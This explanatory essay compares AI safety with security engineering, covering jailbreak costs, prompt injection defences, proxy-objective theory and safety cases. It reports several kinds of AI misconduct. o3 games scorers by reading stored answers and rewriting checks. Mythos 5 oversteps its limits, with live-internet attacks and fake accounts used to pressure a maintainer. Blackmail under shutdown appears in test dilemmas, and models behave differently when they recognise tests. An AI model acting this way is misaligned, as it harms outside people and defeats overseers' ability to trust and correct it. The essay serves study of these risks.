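The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they depend heavily on the attacker's skill. Among the jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 6 percent of the random ones were universal, compared with 77 percent of the expert-guided ones.

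GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test, yet AISI repeatedly broke GPT-5.6's safeguards. These results are compatible because the attackers differed. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. AISI's testers could adapt their attacks, and they could also read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules, which real attackers can't see. A claim that GPT-5.6 resists jailbreaks therefore means little unless it specifies what the attacker knows and can do.

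A misuser can also choose the weakest model. As in Schneier's attack trees, what matters is the cheapest route. Someone who needs help that any of the four models could give therefore pays $58, however well the other three resist misuse. For cyberattacks alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the price at $24.

Companies also pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic once offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a model protected by its new filters, and 183 people spent an estimated total of 3,000 hours without finding one. By the same calculation as for the Swedish students, people like them would probably have needed more than 1,000 hours on average to find one. When Anthropic opened a revised version to the public in February 2025, somebody found a universal jailbreak within about a week.

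The time needed to find a jailbreak matters less if the jailbreak then keeps working for a long time. Suppose an expert needs seven hours to find one that works for 30 days. The expert can then keep access to forbidden help with seven hours of work a month. If the developer blocks each jailbreak after a day, the same access takes 210 hours a month, which is more than a full-time job. Faster detection and repair can therefore protect a model even if jailbreaks get no harder to find.

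### Can anyone stop prompt injection completely?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully eliminated. It compared the problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats a visitor's text as a command. But a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. OpenAI wrote the same month that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

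Models have since become much harder to deceive. In OpenAI's tests with an automated attacker, the share of prompt injections that failed rose from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79 percent for GPT-6 Astra. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, which used 1,810 attacks from earlier contests, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. But people had already written these attacks, and Nasr and colleagues showed that such a test can reveal little about new ones.

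Even a very low failure rate can be useful to an attacker who reaches many agents. If a million agents read a planted message and 99.79 percent ignore it, 2,100 obey it, and the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which ones will.

Engineers can also limit what a deceived agent is able to do. In a design called CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, no model that reads outside material can choose the agent's actions. Suppose Joan asks such an agent to pay her plumber's latest invoice:

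1. One model sees only Joan's request. It writes a short program to find the invoice, read the amount and pay it to the plumber's account in Joan's address book.
2. A second model reads the invoice but has no access to her bank or e-mail. It can return only an amount.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and enforces fixed rules, for example that Joan must approve any payment above $500.

Hidden instructions in the invoice could make the second model return the wrong amount, but they couldn't redirect the money to a stranger or make the agent forward Joan's e-mail. If the software works correctly, these limits hold however the attacker words the instructions, so nobody has to list every possible prompt injection. Joan can lose at most $500 without approving the payment, and that money would go to her plumber.

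The design suits tasks that the agent can plan in advance, but not a request such as "deal with whatever is in my inbox", because the right actions depend on what outsiders have written. The user has to give up some convenience or accept more risk.

A simpler measure is to have the agent ask before it does anything important. OpenAI tested this with office tasks that contained ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Rules about when to ask cut harmful or unauthorized outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The model has to apply these rules itself, so an injection that misleads it may also stop it from asking. A check in ordinary software, like the $500 limit, doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

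### Harm without an attacker

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Other families have since filed similar suits, and some plaintiffs allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. It introduced parental controls in September 2025.

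If the allegations are true, many of these harms involved no attacker. Someone who confides in a chatbot isn't trying to find the message that gets the worst response.

When a harm involves no attacker, a developer can list the ways conversations go wrong, estimate how often each happens, add safeguards and measure again. Suppose users in distress have 10 million conversations with a chatbot each year, and one in 100,000 leads to serious harm, for a total of 100 cases a year. A safeguard that halves the rate prevents about 50 of them, and the benefit should last, because most distressed users won't look for a failure that the safeguard missed.

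Many people are exposed to this kind of harm. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, AISI found that a third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, and 4 percent did so daily. Even if only a small share of these conversations end badly, the number that do can still be large.

The rate is hard to measure, however. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a reviewer would have to read about 300,000 chosen at random to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Developers therefore need automated screening and reports from users, families and doctors, which serve the same purpose as a refinery's failure records.

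OpenAI's published tests can show that one model is safer than another, but they don't supply these rates. GPT-6 Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and in all six categories of tests for users under 18. However, OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so they can't be used to estimate how many people either model harms.

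Ordinary users are also less predictable than mechanical parts such as valves. A teenager who gets a refusal may rephrase the question, say it is for a story or try another chatbot. Many of the warning signs appear only over a long conversation in which no single message looks alarming. OpenAI therefore uses simulated users that respond to the model's answers, much as a security tester would. Developers can use this technique and still aim, as safety engineers do, for a low measured rate of harm.

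### When the harm happens somewhere else

A company that assumes a breach expects to find the intruder on its own network and repair its own systems. An AI developer can close the account of someone who misuses its system, but it can't take back the answers that person has already received, and the victims may have no connection with the developer or the user. The developer also suffers only part of the harm, so it may spend less on protection than the victims would want.

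Misuse can still leave time for detection if one answer isn't enough to cause the harm. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help with practical problems, so it worries less about a single response that gets past one safeguard. Its monitoring for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6 percent of the cyber cases in a deliberately difficult test. If someone needed five such responses, and the monitor independently had an 80.6 percent chance of catching each one, they would get all five unnoticed about once in 3,600 attempts (0.194⁵).

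A universal jailbreak removes that protection, because whatever gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again. A misuser can also divide a project among several accounts or companies, so that no monitor receives enough of the project to recognize it. OpenAI's threat model includes harmless-looking steps spread over several accounts, but OpenAI can't see what the same person asks a competitor's model.

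### Why a model is harder to patch than a browser

When Mozilla learns of a flaw in Firefox, its engineers can usually find the faulty lines of code and change them. A jailbreak can rarely be traced to such a precise cause. Developers have to retrain the model or adjust the filters around it. This may block one version of the jailbreak while similar versions still work.

Repairs do help, but progress on one subject may not carry over to others. After OpenAI strengthened GPT-5.6's safeguards, the success rate of the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search fell from 10 percent to zero. Timm and colleagues' experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but they found at least as many as before for every other subject they tested.

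Stronger safeguards can also block legitimate users. The biosecurity organization SecureBio found that GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent. Fixing a browser flaw that lets a website take over the computer removes nothing useful, because a browser should never allow that. But a question about growing a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or a terrorist, and the model often can't distinguish the two.

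### Weights that nobody can recall

The security pattern works worst for open-weight models. Someone who misuses one on a private computer can remove the developer's filters, and the developer can't see the conversations or close an account. If testers find a new jailbreak, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone delete the old one. According to Davies, open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

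The developer can instead try to remove the dangerous ability before release. OpenAI tried this in 2025 with its open-weight gpt-oss models by filtering some material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of their training data.

Removing an ability from a model is like a safety engineer replacing a flammable solvent with a harmless one, which protects against both accidents and sabotage. But someone with the model's weights can train it further and may restore the ability. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but might not withstand such retraining.

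A company that runs its own model can respond to a new attack by changing its filters. But once a developer releases a model's weights, any protection built into them has to withstand every retraining method anyone invents for as long as copies exist.

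## Does a model's own optimization behave like an attacker?

People who misuse a model or plant instructions for it deliberately look for its weak points. Training can also find weak points, although nobody wants it to. Developers train a model partly by letting it attempt tasks and strengthening the behavior that scores well. The score is a *proxy objective*, a measurable target that stands in for what the developers want. If an unwanted behavior also scores well, training can strengthen it, whether or not anyone listed it as a hazard.

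Suppose a hospital's planning system divides ten units of effort between *x*, the number of patients treated, and *y*, the care each patient gets. The true value is *xy*, but the system maximizes a proxy, *x* alone. At (5, 5) the proxy is 5 and the true value is 25. Moving to (8, 2) raises the proxy to 8 and lowers the true value to 16. At (10, 0) the proxy reaches its maximum of 10 and the true value is zero.

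A random fault would do far less damage. If it shifts one unit in either direction, the true value falls only from 25 to 24. An optimizer keeps taking units from *y*, because each one improves its score.

### When does an incomplete goal do harm?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this happens in general. Their model makes four main assumptions:

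- People care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
- Resources are limited, so nobody can keep raising every attribute.
- The proxy objective leaves out at least one attribute and rises with each one it includes.
- The proxy never changes, and the system eventually pushes it as high as it can go.

If such a system settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its minimum. That outcome may still be tolerable, and a guaranteed disaster requires two more conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. If both hold, then for any level *u*, however bad, optimization eventually lowers true utility to *u* or below.

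The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all states whose true utility is at least *u*. From there, the system can take a little from an omitted attribute and spend the freed resources on one the proxy counts. This raises the score, so the new state's true utility must be below *u*. The argument doesn't depend on how the system searches or whether it intends harm. In the hospital example, the damage stops when *y* reaches zero only because *y* can't go any lower.

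Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a content recommendation system. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only the first two in the proxy, because well-being is very hard to measure. The table shows one possible course from an invented starting point.

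| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

In the first half of this process, the proxy and the true utility rise together. Designers who checked the results then would find that optimization was helping, and might well continue.

The last assumption is the least realistic, since developers do stop training and change their targets. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined two remedies that relax it or limit the search. The first requires the system to keep every omitted attribute constant, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But developers would then need a way to protect a large and unknown set of attributes, which brings back the problem of the incomplete list.

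In the second remedy, people keep updating the proxy so that it covers whatever matters most at the moment. At the hospital, they would switch the target to *y* whenever *x* got ahead, keeping the system near (5, 5). This works if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't stop them from changing its target. It resembles a defender's race to contain an intruder before serious harm occurs. If the system can be wasteful, the only policy that guarantees no loss is to switch it off immediately.

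A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding something it shouldn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in a simple case, even a small reward for getting partway to a goal can keep a system from ever pursuing it. Suppose the system can reach the goal only about once every 1,000 steps and earns 100 points each time, while waiting at the halfway point earns 5 points a step. Pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 points a step, so the best-scoring policy is to wait forever.

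### The nearest unblocked strategy

Developers might simply forbid each bad behavior as they discover it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of advanced AI, explained why he expects this to fail in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. He imagines an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Its programmers are encouraged and give it more computing power, and the following happens:

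1. The AI becomes able to consider more plans, and the one that scores best is to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty of 100 points for that.
2. The best plan is now to give people cocaine. The programmers penalize every drug on the official list of prohibited substances.
3. The AI plans to invent a new drug. The programmers penalize forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug.
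4. The AI plans to build a separate machine that administers heroin, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for it. The programmers block each of these.
5. The AI goes back to the garbage, and all seems well. Later it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and finds that it can alter people's brains to produce opiates themselves.

Each time the programmers removed the best-scoring plan, the next best was usually a close relative of it. A forum post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, explains that the forbidden behavior probably scored very well, so similar behaviors are likely to score well too. Penalizing heroin therefore directs the search toward cocaine, whereas putting a new seal on one of the refinery's pipes doesn't make the others more likely to leak.

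Yudkowsky's argument has three preconditions. First, the AI has to search for whatever achieves its goal. Second, the range of possible plans has to be too complicated for people to describe every plan similar to a bad one. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer who forbids the center square can check that no other square is equivalent to it, but nobody can do the same for every drug or trick. Third, people must be unable to define exactly what they value. Chess is complicated too, but programmers can define winning exactly, so they don't have to forbid bad moves one at a time.

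A commenter named Paul replied that this mainly discredits one kind of design, an AI that maximizes an explicitly stated goal with penalties attached. He thought sensible developers would not build one, because it "looks totally doomed". Yudkowsky answered that other designs would probably search for a maximum in the same way once somebody filled in the details.

Today's language models fall between these positions. Developers train them to maximize scores, which are explicit targets, though nobody writes a happiness function into them. The final steps of the story, unlike the first few, also require an AI that can resist its programmers. Yudkowsky recommends restricting an AI to kinds of plans that people have approved, instead of allowing every plan except the forbidden ones. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the same advice for computer access in 1975.

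### A model that edits its own exam

For many years, developers have seen *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well by a route its designers didn't intend. Older systems couldn't understand what their designers intended. One that learned to play a boat-racing game had no concept of a race. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes cases that a lack of understanding doesn't explain.

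METR gave OpenAI's model o3 a range of programming and AI research tasks. One task was to write a fast program, whose output the scoring software would compare with a known correct answer. The program o3 wrote searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring software had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. In another case, o3 replaced the part of the scorer that checked whether two results were equal, so that the check always passed.

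The rate of cheating varied greatly with the task. METR found cheating in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suspects this was partly because the model could read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench. That advantage is similar to an attacker's having the plans of a building. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

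When METR asked o3 afterward whether its plan for the fast program had followed the user's intentions, it answered "no" all ten times. METR then added different instructions to another task and ran each version 20 times. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. When the instructions said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs, though METR admits that the model may have recognized this story as contrived. METR also paid human testers for high scores and knows of only one who cheated like this, though some occasionally cheated in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late.

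These runs didn't train the model, so the scores had no effect on it. METR takes the behavior as evidence of what the model had already learned in training. The cheating was easy to spot, because o3's output usually described it and the resulting programs often plainly didn't work. METR considered the direct harm small.

Even so, METR probably didn't find every case. It tested two ways of detecting cheating on runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One flagged suspiciously high scores, and the other used another AI model to read the records. The first found three cases and the second found four, including two that both found. The fish-counting formula gives an estimate of 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 cases, of which the two methods together had found five. This is only a rough guide because the numbers are so small, and both methods could easily miss the same subtle case.

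Developers can punish the cheating they detect, but METR warns that this may make the problem harder to see. Suppose a model cheats 100 times in training and a monitor catches 95 of the attempts. If developers penalize those 95, the other five still earn full reward, so training strengthens whatever made them hard to catch. OpenAI has observed this effect in models trained against a monitor, which sometimes learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed. METR prefers to fix the flaw in the scoring program so that the trick no longer works on any attempt.

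### Training on the exam questions

Experiments can partly answer whether developers can fix bad behavior by showing a model better examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic, mainly on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent is about to be shut down and could blackmail the engineer responsible, who it discovers is having an affair. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

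The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. This cut the average rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. They then trained it on new answers that explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. A larger set of such answers brought it down to about 1 percent.

But training on near-copies of the test didn't improve results on separate, broader audits. It also made the original test less useful, because a low score was now only weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

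Kutasov and colleagues had more success training on conversations they wrote, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. This matched the best result on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and also improved scores on the broader audit. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, and in one experiment reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

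Kutasov and colleagues write that they "obviously can't enumerate and train on every possible scenario", which is a security engineer's reason for giving up complete lists. Their results, however, don't look like those of an opponent who tries another route when one is blocked. In Yudkowsky's story, blocking heroin made cocaine the best plan. Training on the dilemmas reduced misbehavior on them but seems to have left misbehavior elsewhere roughly as it was, which a safety engineer would recognize as an ordinary incomplete repair.

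The experiment can't settle the question for reward hacking, because nothing was rewarding the model for blackmail. In the fictional dilemmas, the model mostly fell back on habits from its earlier training, such as acting like the AIs in science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

Another experiment suggests that even narrow repairs can work outside the conditions they were developed in. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers,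 who had up to eight hours each. All ten faults already had public tests, so the experiment shows that developers can often repair the faults on their list, but it doesn't identify faults missing from that list.

Other researchers at Anthropic are less hopeful. Lindsey (2026), writing for the team that studies what happens inside the company's models, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had found exceptions, mostly on smaller models, and acknowledged that they did not know how well their methods would work on more capable ones.

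### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the task and affected real people and organizations.

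AISI (2026) counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges, according to its incident report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. In the worst of these, AISI reports, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The attack failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

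To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 frequently used invalid arguments to conclude that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

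Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed this and several related incidents on poor operational security and two faults in the company's models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". On that account, the model was not hostile to the maintainer, whose project was just a route to the protected data. AISI had asked for an attack on a simulated network, and the model found a route that led outside it.

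A maintainer who receives malicious code from several fake accounts needs the same defenses whether a criminal or an overzealous AI agent sent it. But the difference matters a great deal to the model's developer. Better boundaries or training might stop a model that goes too far in pursuit of a task, while a model that aimed to harm people might look for a way around both.

The reported rates also depend heavily on what a model has the opportunity to do. After discovering that Claude models had broken into real systems during other tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four such incidents and none of similar or worse severity among the rest. That is about one in 120 million, compared with about one in five for Mythos 5 in AISI's test. But in most of those records the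 model had no comparable opportunity, because the records came from many kinds of training and testing, often with no internet connection. The lower figure is therefore not a useful estimate of how often a model with a hacking task and an open connection would break into real systems.

In all those four cases, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had made this false. A mistaken belief that no real people were involved may partly excuse the model. That excuse is weaker for Mythos 5, which often attacked in the replays even where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

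### What if the model recognizes the test?

In the replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often said that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the lower attack rate.

A simple example shows why this is hard to settle. Suppose a model misbehaves 1 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 10 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects half of the tests, the measured rate is 5.5 percent. If its successor has the same two rates but suspects 90 percent of the tests, the measured rate is 1.9 percent. The successor appears about three times safer, although only its ability to recognize a test has changed. If it suspected a test only 10 percent of the time in real use,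 it would misbehave 9.1 percent of the time.

A safety engineer can normally assume that a part such as a valve fails at the same rate in the laboratory as in the plant under the same conditions, because the part doesn't respond to being inspected. That assumption does not hold for a model that recognizes tests and behaves differently in them. The model can do this without any plan to deceive, much as drivers slow down near a speed camera out of habit.

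Suspicion can also make behavior worse. This may have happened in the July incident, where the belief that the targets were simulated served as a reason to attack them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation isn't real. They worry that invalid excuses will make it harder to monitor models and to interpret their behavior in simulations.

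Models currently write out much of their reasoning before they act, so researchers can read it, but this evidence is weakening. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore developing ways to inspect models' internals directly.

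### Should developers treat the model as an adversary?

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for doing so in two 2017 essays on the "security mindset." He contrasts it with "ordinary paranoia," which means imagining attacks and blocking them. An ordinarily paranoid engineer might protect a password file with another layer of encryption. An engineer with a security mindset stores only a scrambled version of each password. This is enough to check a log-in but doesn't reveal the password, so users are much safer even if somebody steals the file. The second engineer wants a short argument for why the system is safe, based on as few assumptions as possible. The designers of security kernels wanted the same thing.

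Yudkowsky thinks advanced AI needs this standard because a powerful search tests every weak assumption in a design. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work supports him to the extent that real systems resemble their model. METR's findings also support him. Without needing to be hostile, o3 found flaws in scoring programs that METR had tried to make robust to cheating.

The machine learning researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that the comparison with computer security is misleading. Burglars exist whatever a bank does, but developers who begin to train a model will face an intelligent opponent only if the training produces one. Pope also argued that neural networks are unlike the systems on which security engineers formed their intuitions. Neural networks often keep working after crude changes that would ruin a cipher, so there is less reason to expect that one small mistake will be fatal.

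Developers can also control a model in ways that a bank can't control a burglar. They choose what the model learns from, can put thousands of copies through trial runs, and can retrain it when they dislike the results. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments show that this control has real effects, including in situations the training didn't cover. But developers exercise much of it through proxy objectives, so an error in how the model is scored can shape the tendencies that were supposed to make it safe.

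Yudkowsky has proposed a "non-adversarial principle", under which designers should never create a system that works against them and rely on restraints to stop it. On this view, if a model is searching for a way past its safeguards, the designers have already made a mistake, and adding another safeguard doesn't correct it. He and Pope therefore want the same kind of model, but they disagree about how easily training goes wrong and how much evidence developers need that it hasn't.

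The evidence favors Pope's view of what current models are like and Yudkowsky's view of how to check them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. The incidents of 2026 mostly fit the pattern of a model pursuing its task too far. But developers who assume the model has good intentions when they design a test will miss the failures that a strong search is likely to find.

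### Errors, reward hacking and deception

The phrase "misaligned AI" covers several different cases, which the three properties of an adaptive source of harm help distinguish. The table adds a row for models that go too far in pursuing a task, as Mythos 5 did.

| Source of harm | Selects among failure routes | Responds to safeguards | Learns across attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error, such as a wrong drug dose | No | No | No |
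| Reward hacking during training | Yes, because training strengthens whatever scores well | Yes, because a penalty on one trick leaves others to strengthen | Yes, over a great many attempts |
| Trained model that goes too far in pursuit of a task | Yes, among the routes it can find | Yes, by trying another route when one fails | Within a run, but not normally between runs |
| Deliberate deception by a trained model | Yes, including when to behave well | Yes, by hiding what monitors look for | Within a run, and further if it can leave itself notes or influence its own training |

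A plain error can be as deadly as an attack, but fixing one such error doesn't make another more likely. If a model gives a wrong dose in one of every 100,000 answers, developers can measure that rate and reduce it.

Reward hacking in training has all three properties without any intent, like an infection that becomes resistant to an antibiotic. The comparison with an attacker is accurate here, but the target is the score. A flaw in the scoring program that would turn up by chance once in a million attempts may still come to dominate training, because each success makes the next one more likely. Unlike a hospital with a resistant infection, developers can pause training, repair the scoring program and start again from an earlier version of the model.

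A model that gets a high score by an unintended route is deceptive only if it also acts to make people believe something false. When o3 cheated in METR's tests, it usually described the trick plainly, so those cases are weak evidence that it was trying to deceive anyone who read the record. The fake accounts in the July incident were deceptive, but their target was the maintainer. Lindsey also mentions AI systems that tried to cover up disallowed actions. Those systems behaved more like an attacker working against the defenders themselves, because hiding an action makes sense only if somebody might object to it.

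Even a deceptive model would differ from a human attacker in two ways. Its weights normally stay fixed after release, which helps developers because other copies don't learn from one copy's failure to get past a safeguard. But all the copies also have the same weights, so if one would deceive its users under certain conditions, the rest probably would too. A company that runs a million copies therefore can't count on honest copies to outvote deceptive ones.

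## What would a safety case built on the security pattern claim?

Suppose a developer wants to assure the public that its new model will not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company has already seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for such weapons (statement reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). A safety engineer and a security engineer would defend the developer's claim differently, and their defenses would depend on different lists being complete.

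### The claim as a hazard list

A safety engineer would treat harmful help as a malfunction and work through it much as the refinery's team worked through its pipes:

1. Biologists list the steps a novice would have to complete and the kinds of help a model could give with each.
2. The developer writes test requests for every kind of help and measures how often the model gives a useful answer.
3. Engineers add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its answers, and measure again.
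4. The developer argues that the remaining rate is low enough.

Suppose the model gives useful answers to only 2 of 2,000 test requests. That low rate offers little protection against a novice with a universal jailbreak, who may get every answer in one afternoon.

This version needs complete lists of the steps, the kinds of help, and the ways of asking. Biologists can hope to get the first two nearly right for known routes to a weapon, but the ways of asking are endless. The measured rate still helps predict what happens when nobody tries to get around the safeguards, such as when a curious student asks a question the model shouldn't answer.

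### The same claim against an attacker

A security engineer would say who the novice is, how much work the safeguards add, and what happens when they fail. The table gives one possible version. The $30,000 limit comes from a published example, and the other figures are invented.

| Part of the claim | What the developer asserts | What still has to be complete |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The safeguards protect detailed help with the steps at which novices usually fail | The list of those steps |
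| Attacker | One person with no relevant training and less than $30,000, who may buy or copy jailbreaks but can't steal the model's weights or recruit an expert | The list of abilities that matter |
| Effort resisted | Getting the help takes at least 60 working days of evading safeguards | The range of methods that the testers try |
| Detection and response | The developer notices a new universal jailbreak within a week, and blocks it or restricts access within a month | The detection rules |
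| Residual harm | The model adds at most five expected deaths a year | The routes from the model's help to a death |
| Events that void the case | Somebody steals the weights, a jailbreak works for over a month, the model gains new abilities, or novices turn out to need less time than the developer assumed | The list of such events |

The developer no longer has to list every way of asking, only the items in the last column. A biologist might object that many novices could find an expert to help them, and the developer would then have to widen the attacker model or admit that the claim doesn't cover novices with expert help. The table also shows that the claim doesn't cover a trained virologist or a government laboratory.

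The detection rules are the hardest list to check from outside. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and retroactively raised its risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The gap shows that a promise to respond within a month gives little protection if the month starts only when somebody notices the problem, though it doesn't mean that every safeguard had failed.

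### Where could the numbers come from?

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could fill in such a table. The developer checks users' identities, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters requests and answers, and bans suspicious accounts. It also pays for jailbreaks, including ones sold on black markets, and updates its defenses every 24 hours.

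A red team then tries to get the model to answer a set of harmful requests that experts chose as representative. The developer records how many requests each tester gets answered and how long it takes. Real bans would make these tests slow and erratic, so the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their recorded totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. If that takes 20 hours, the developer adds 60 hours to the total of a tester it would have banned three times.

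To turn hours into harm, Clymer and colleagues compare the world with and without the model:

Added risk = (risk with the protected model) − (risk with no model)

Each risk equals the number of serious attempts a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the average harm from a success. An attempt is serious if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. Safeguards lower the chance of success by using up the novice's time.

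Suppose five novices a year each spend 100 days on an attempt, and a successful attempt kills 10,000 people on average. If evading the safeguards takes 60 of those days, each novice gets only as far as someone with an unprotected model would get in 40 days.

| Situation | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| Model without safeguards | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
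| Model with safeguards | 1 in 5,000 | 10 |

The protected model therefore adds five expected deaths a year, and the unprotected one would add 45. The developer compares the added risk with a threshold it set beforehand.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing and defeating all the safeguards. In their example, the yearly risk took three months to rise above the threshold, because novices still needed time to complete their attempts. A developer that restores the safeguards or restricts access within one month would therefore act in time. Like a defender responding to an intruder, the developer has to act before the attacker finishes, but it has months instead of hours.

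The result mixes the two patterns. The attacker model, the measured effort and the planned response come from security, while the expected number of deaths comes from safety. The safety part raises the same problem the Department of Homeland Security had with terrorism, because somebody has to estimate how many people will try. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts. If news of a powerful model drew 15 attempts a year instead of five, the expected deaths associated with the protected model would rise from 10 to 30, and the expected deaths it adds would rise from five to 25, even with the same safeguards.

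Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that developers can choose conservative values. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

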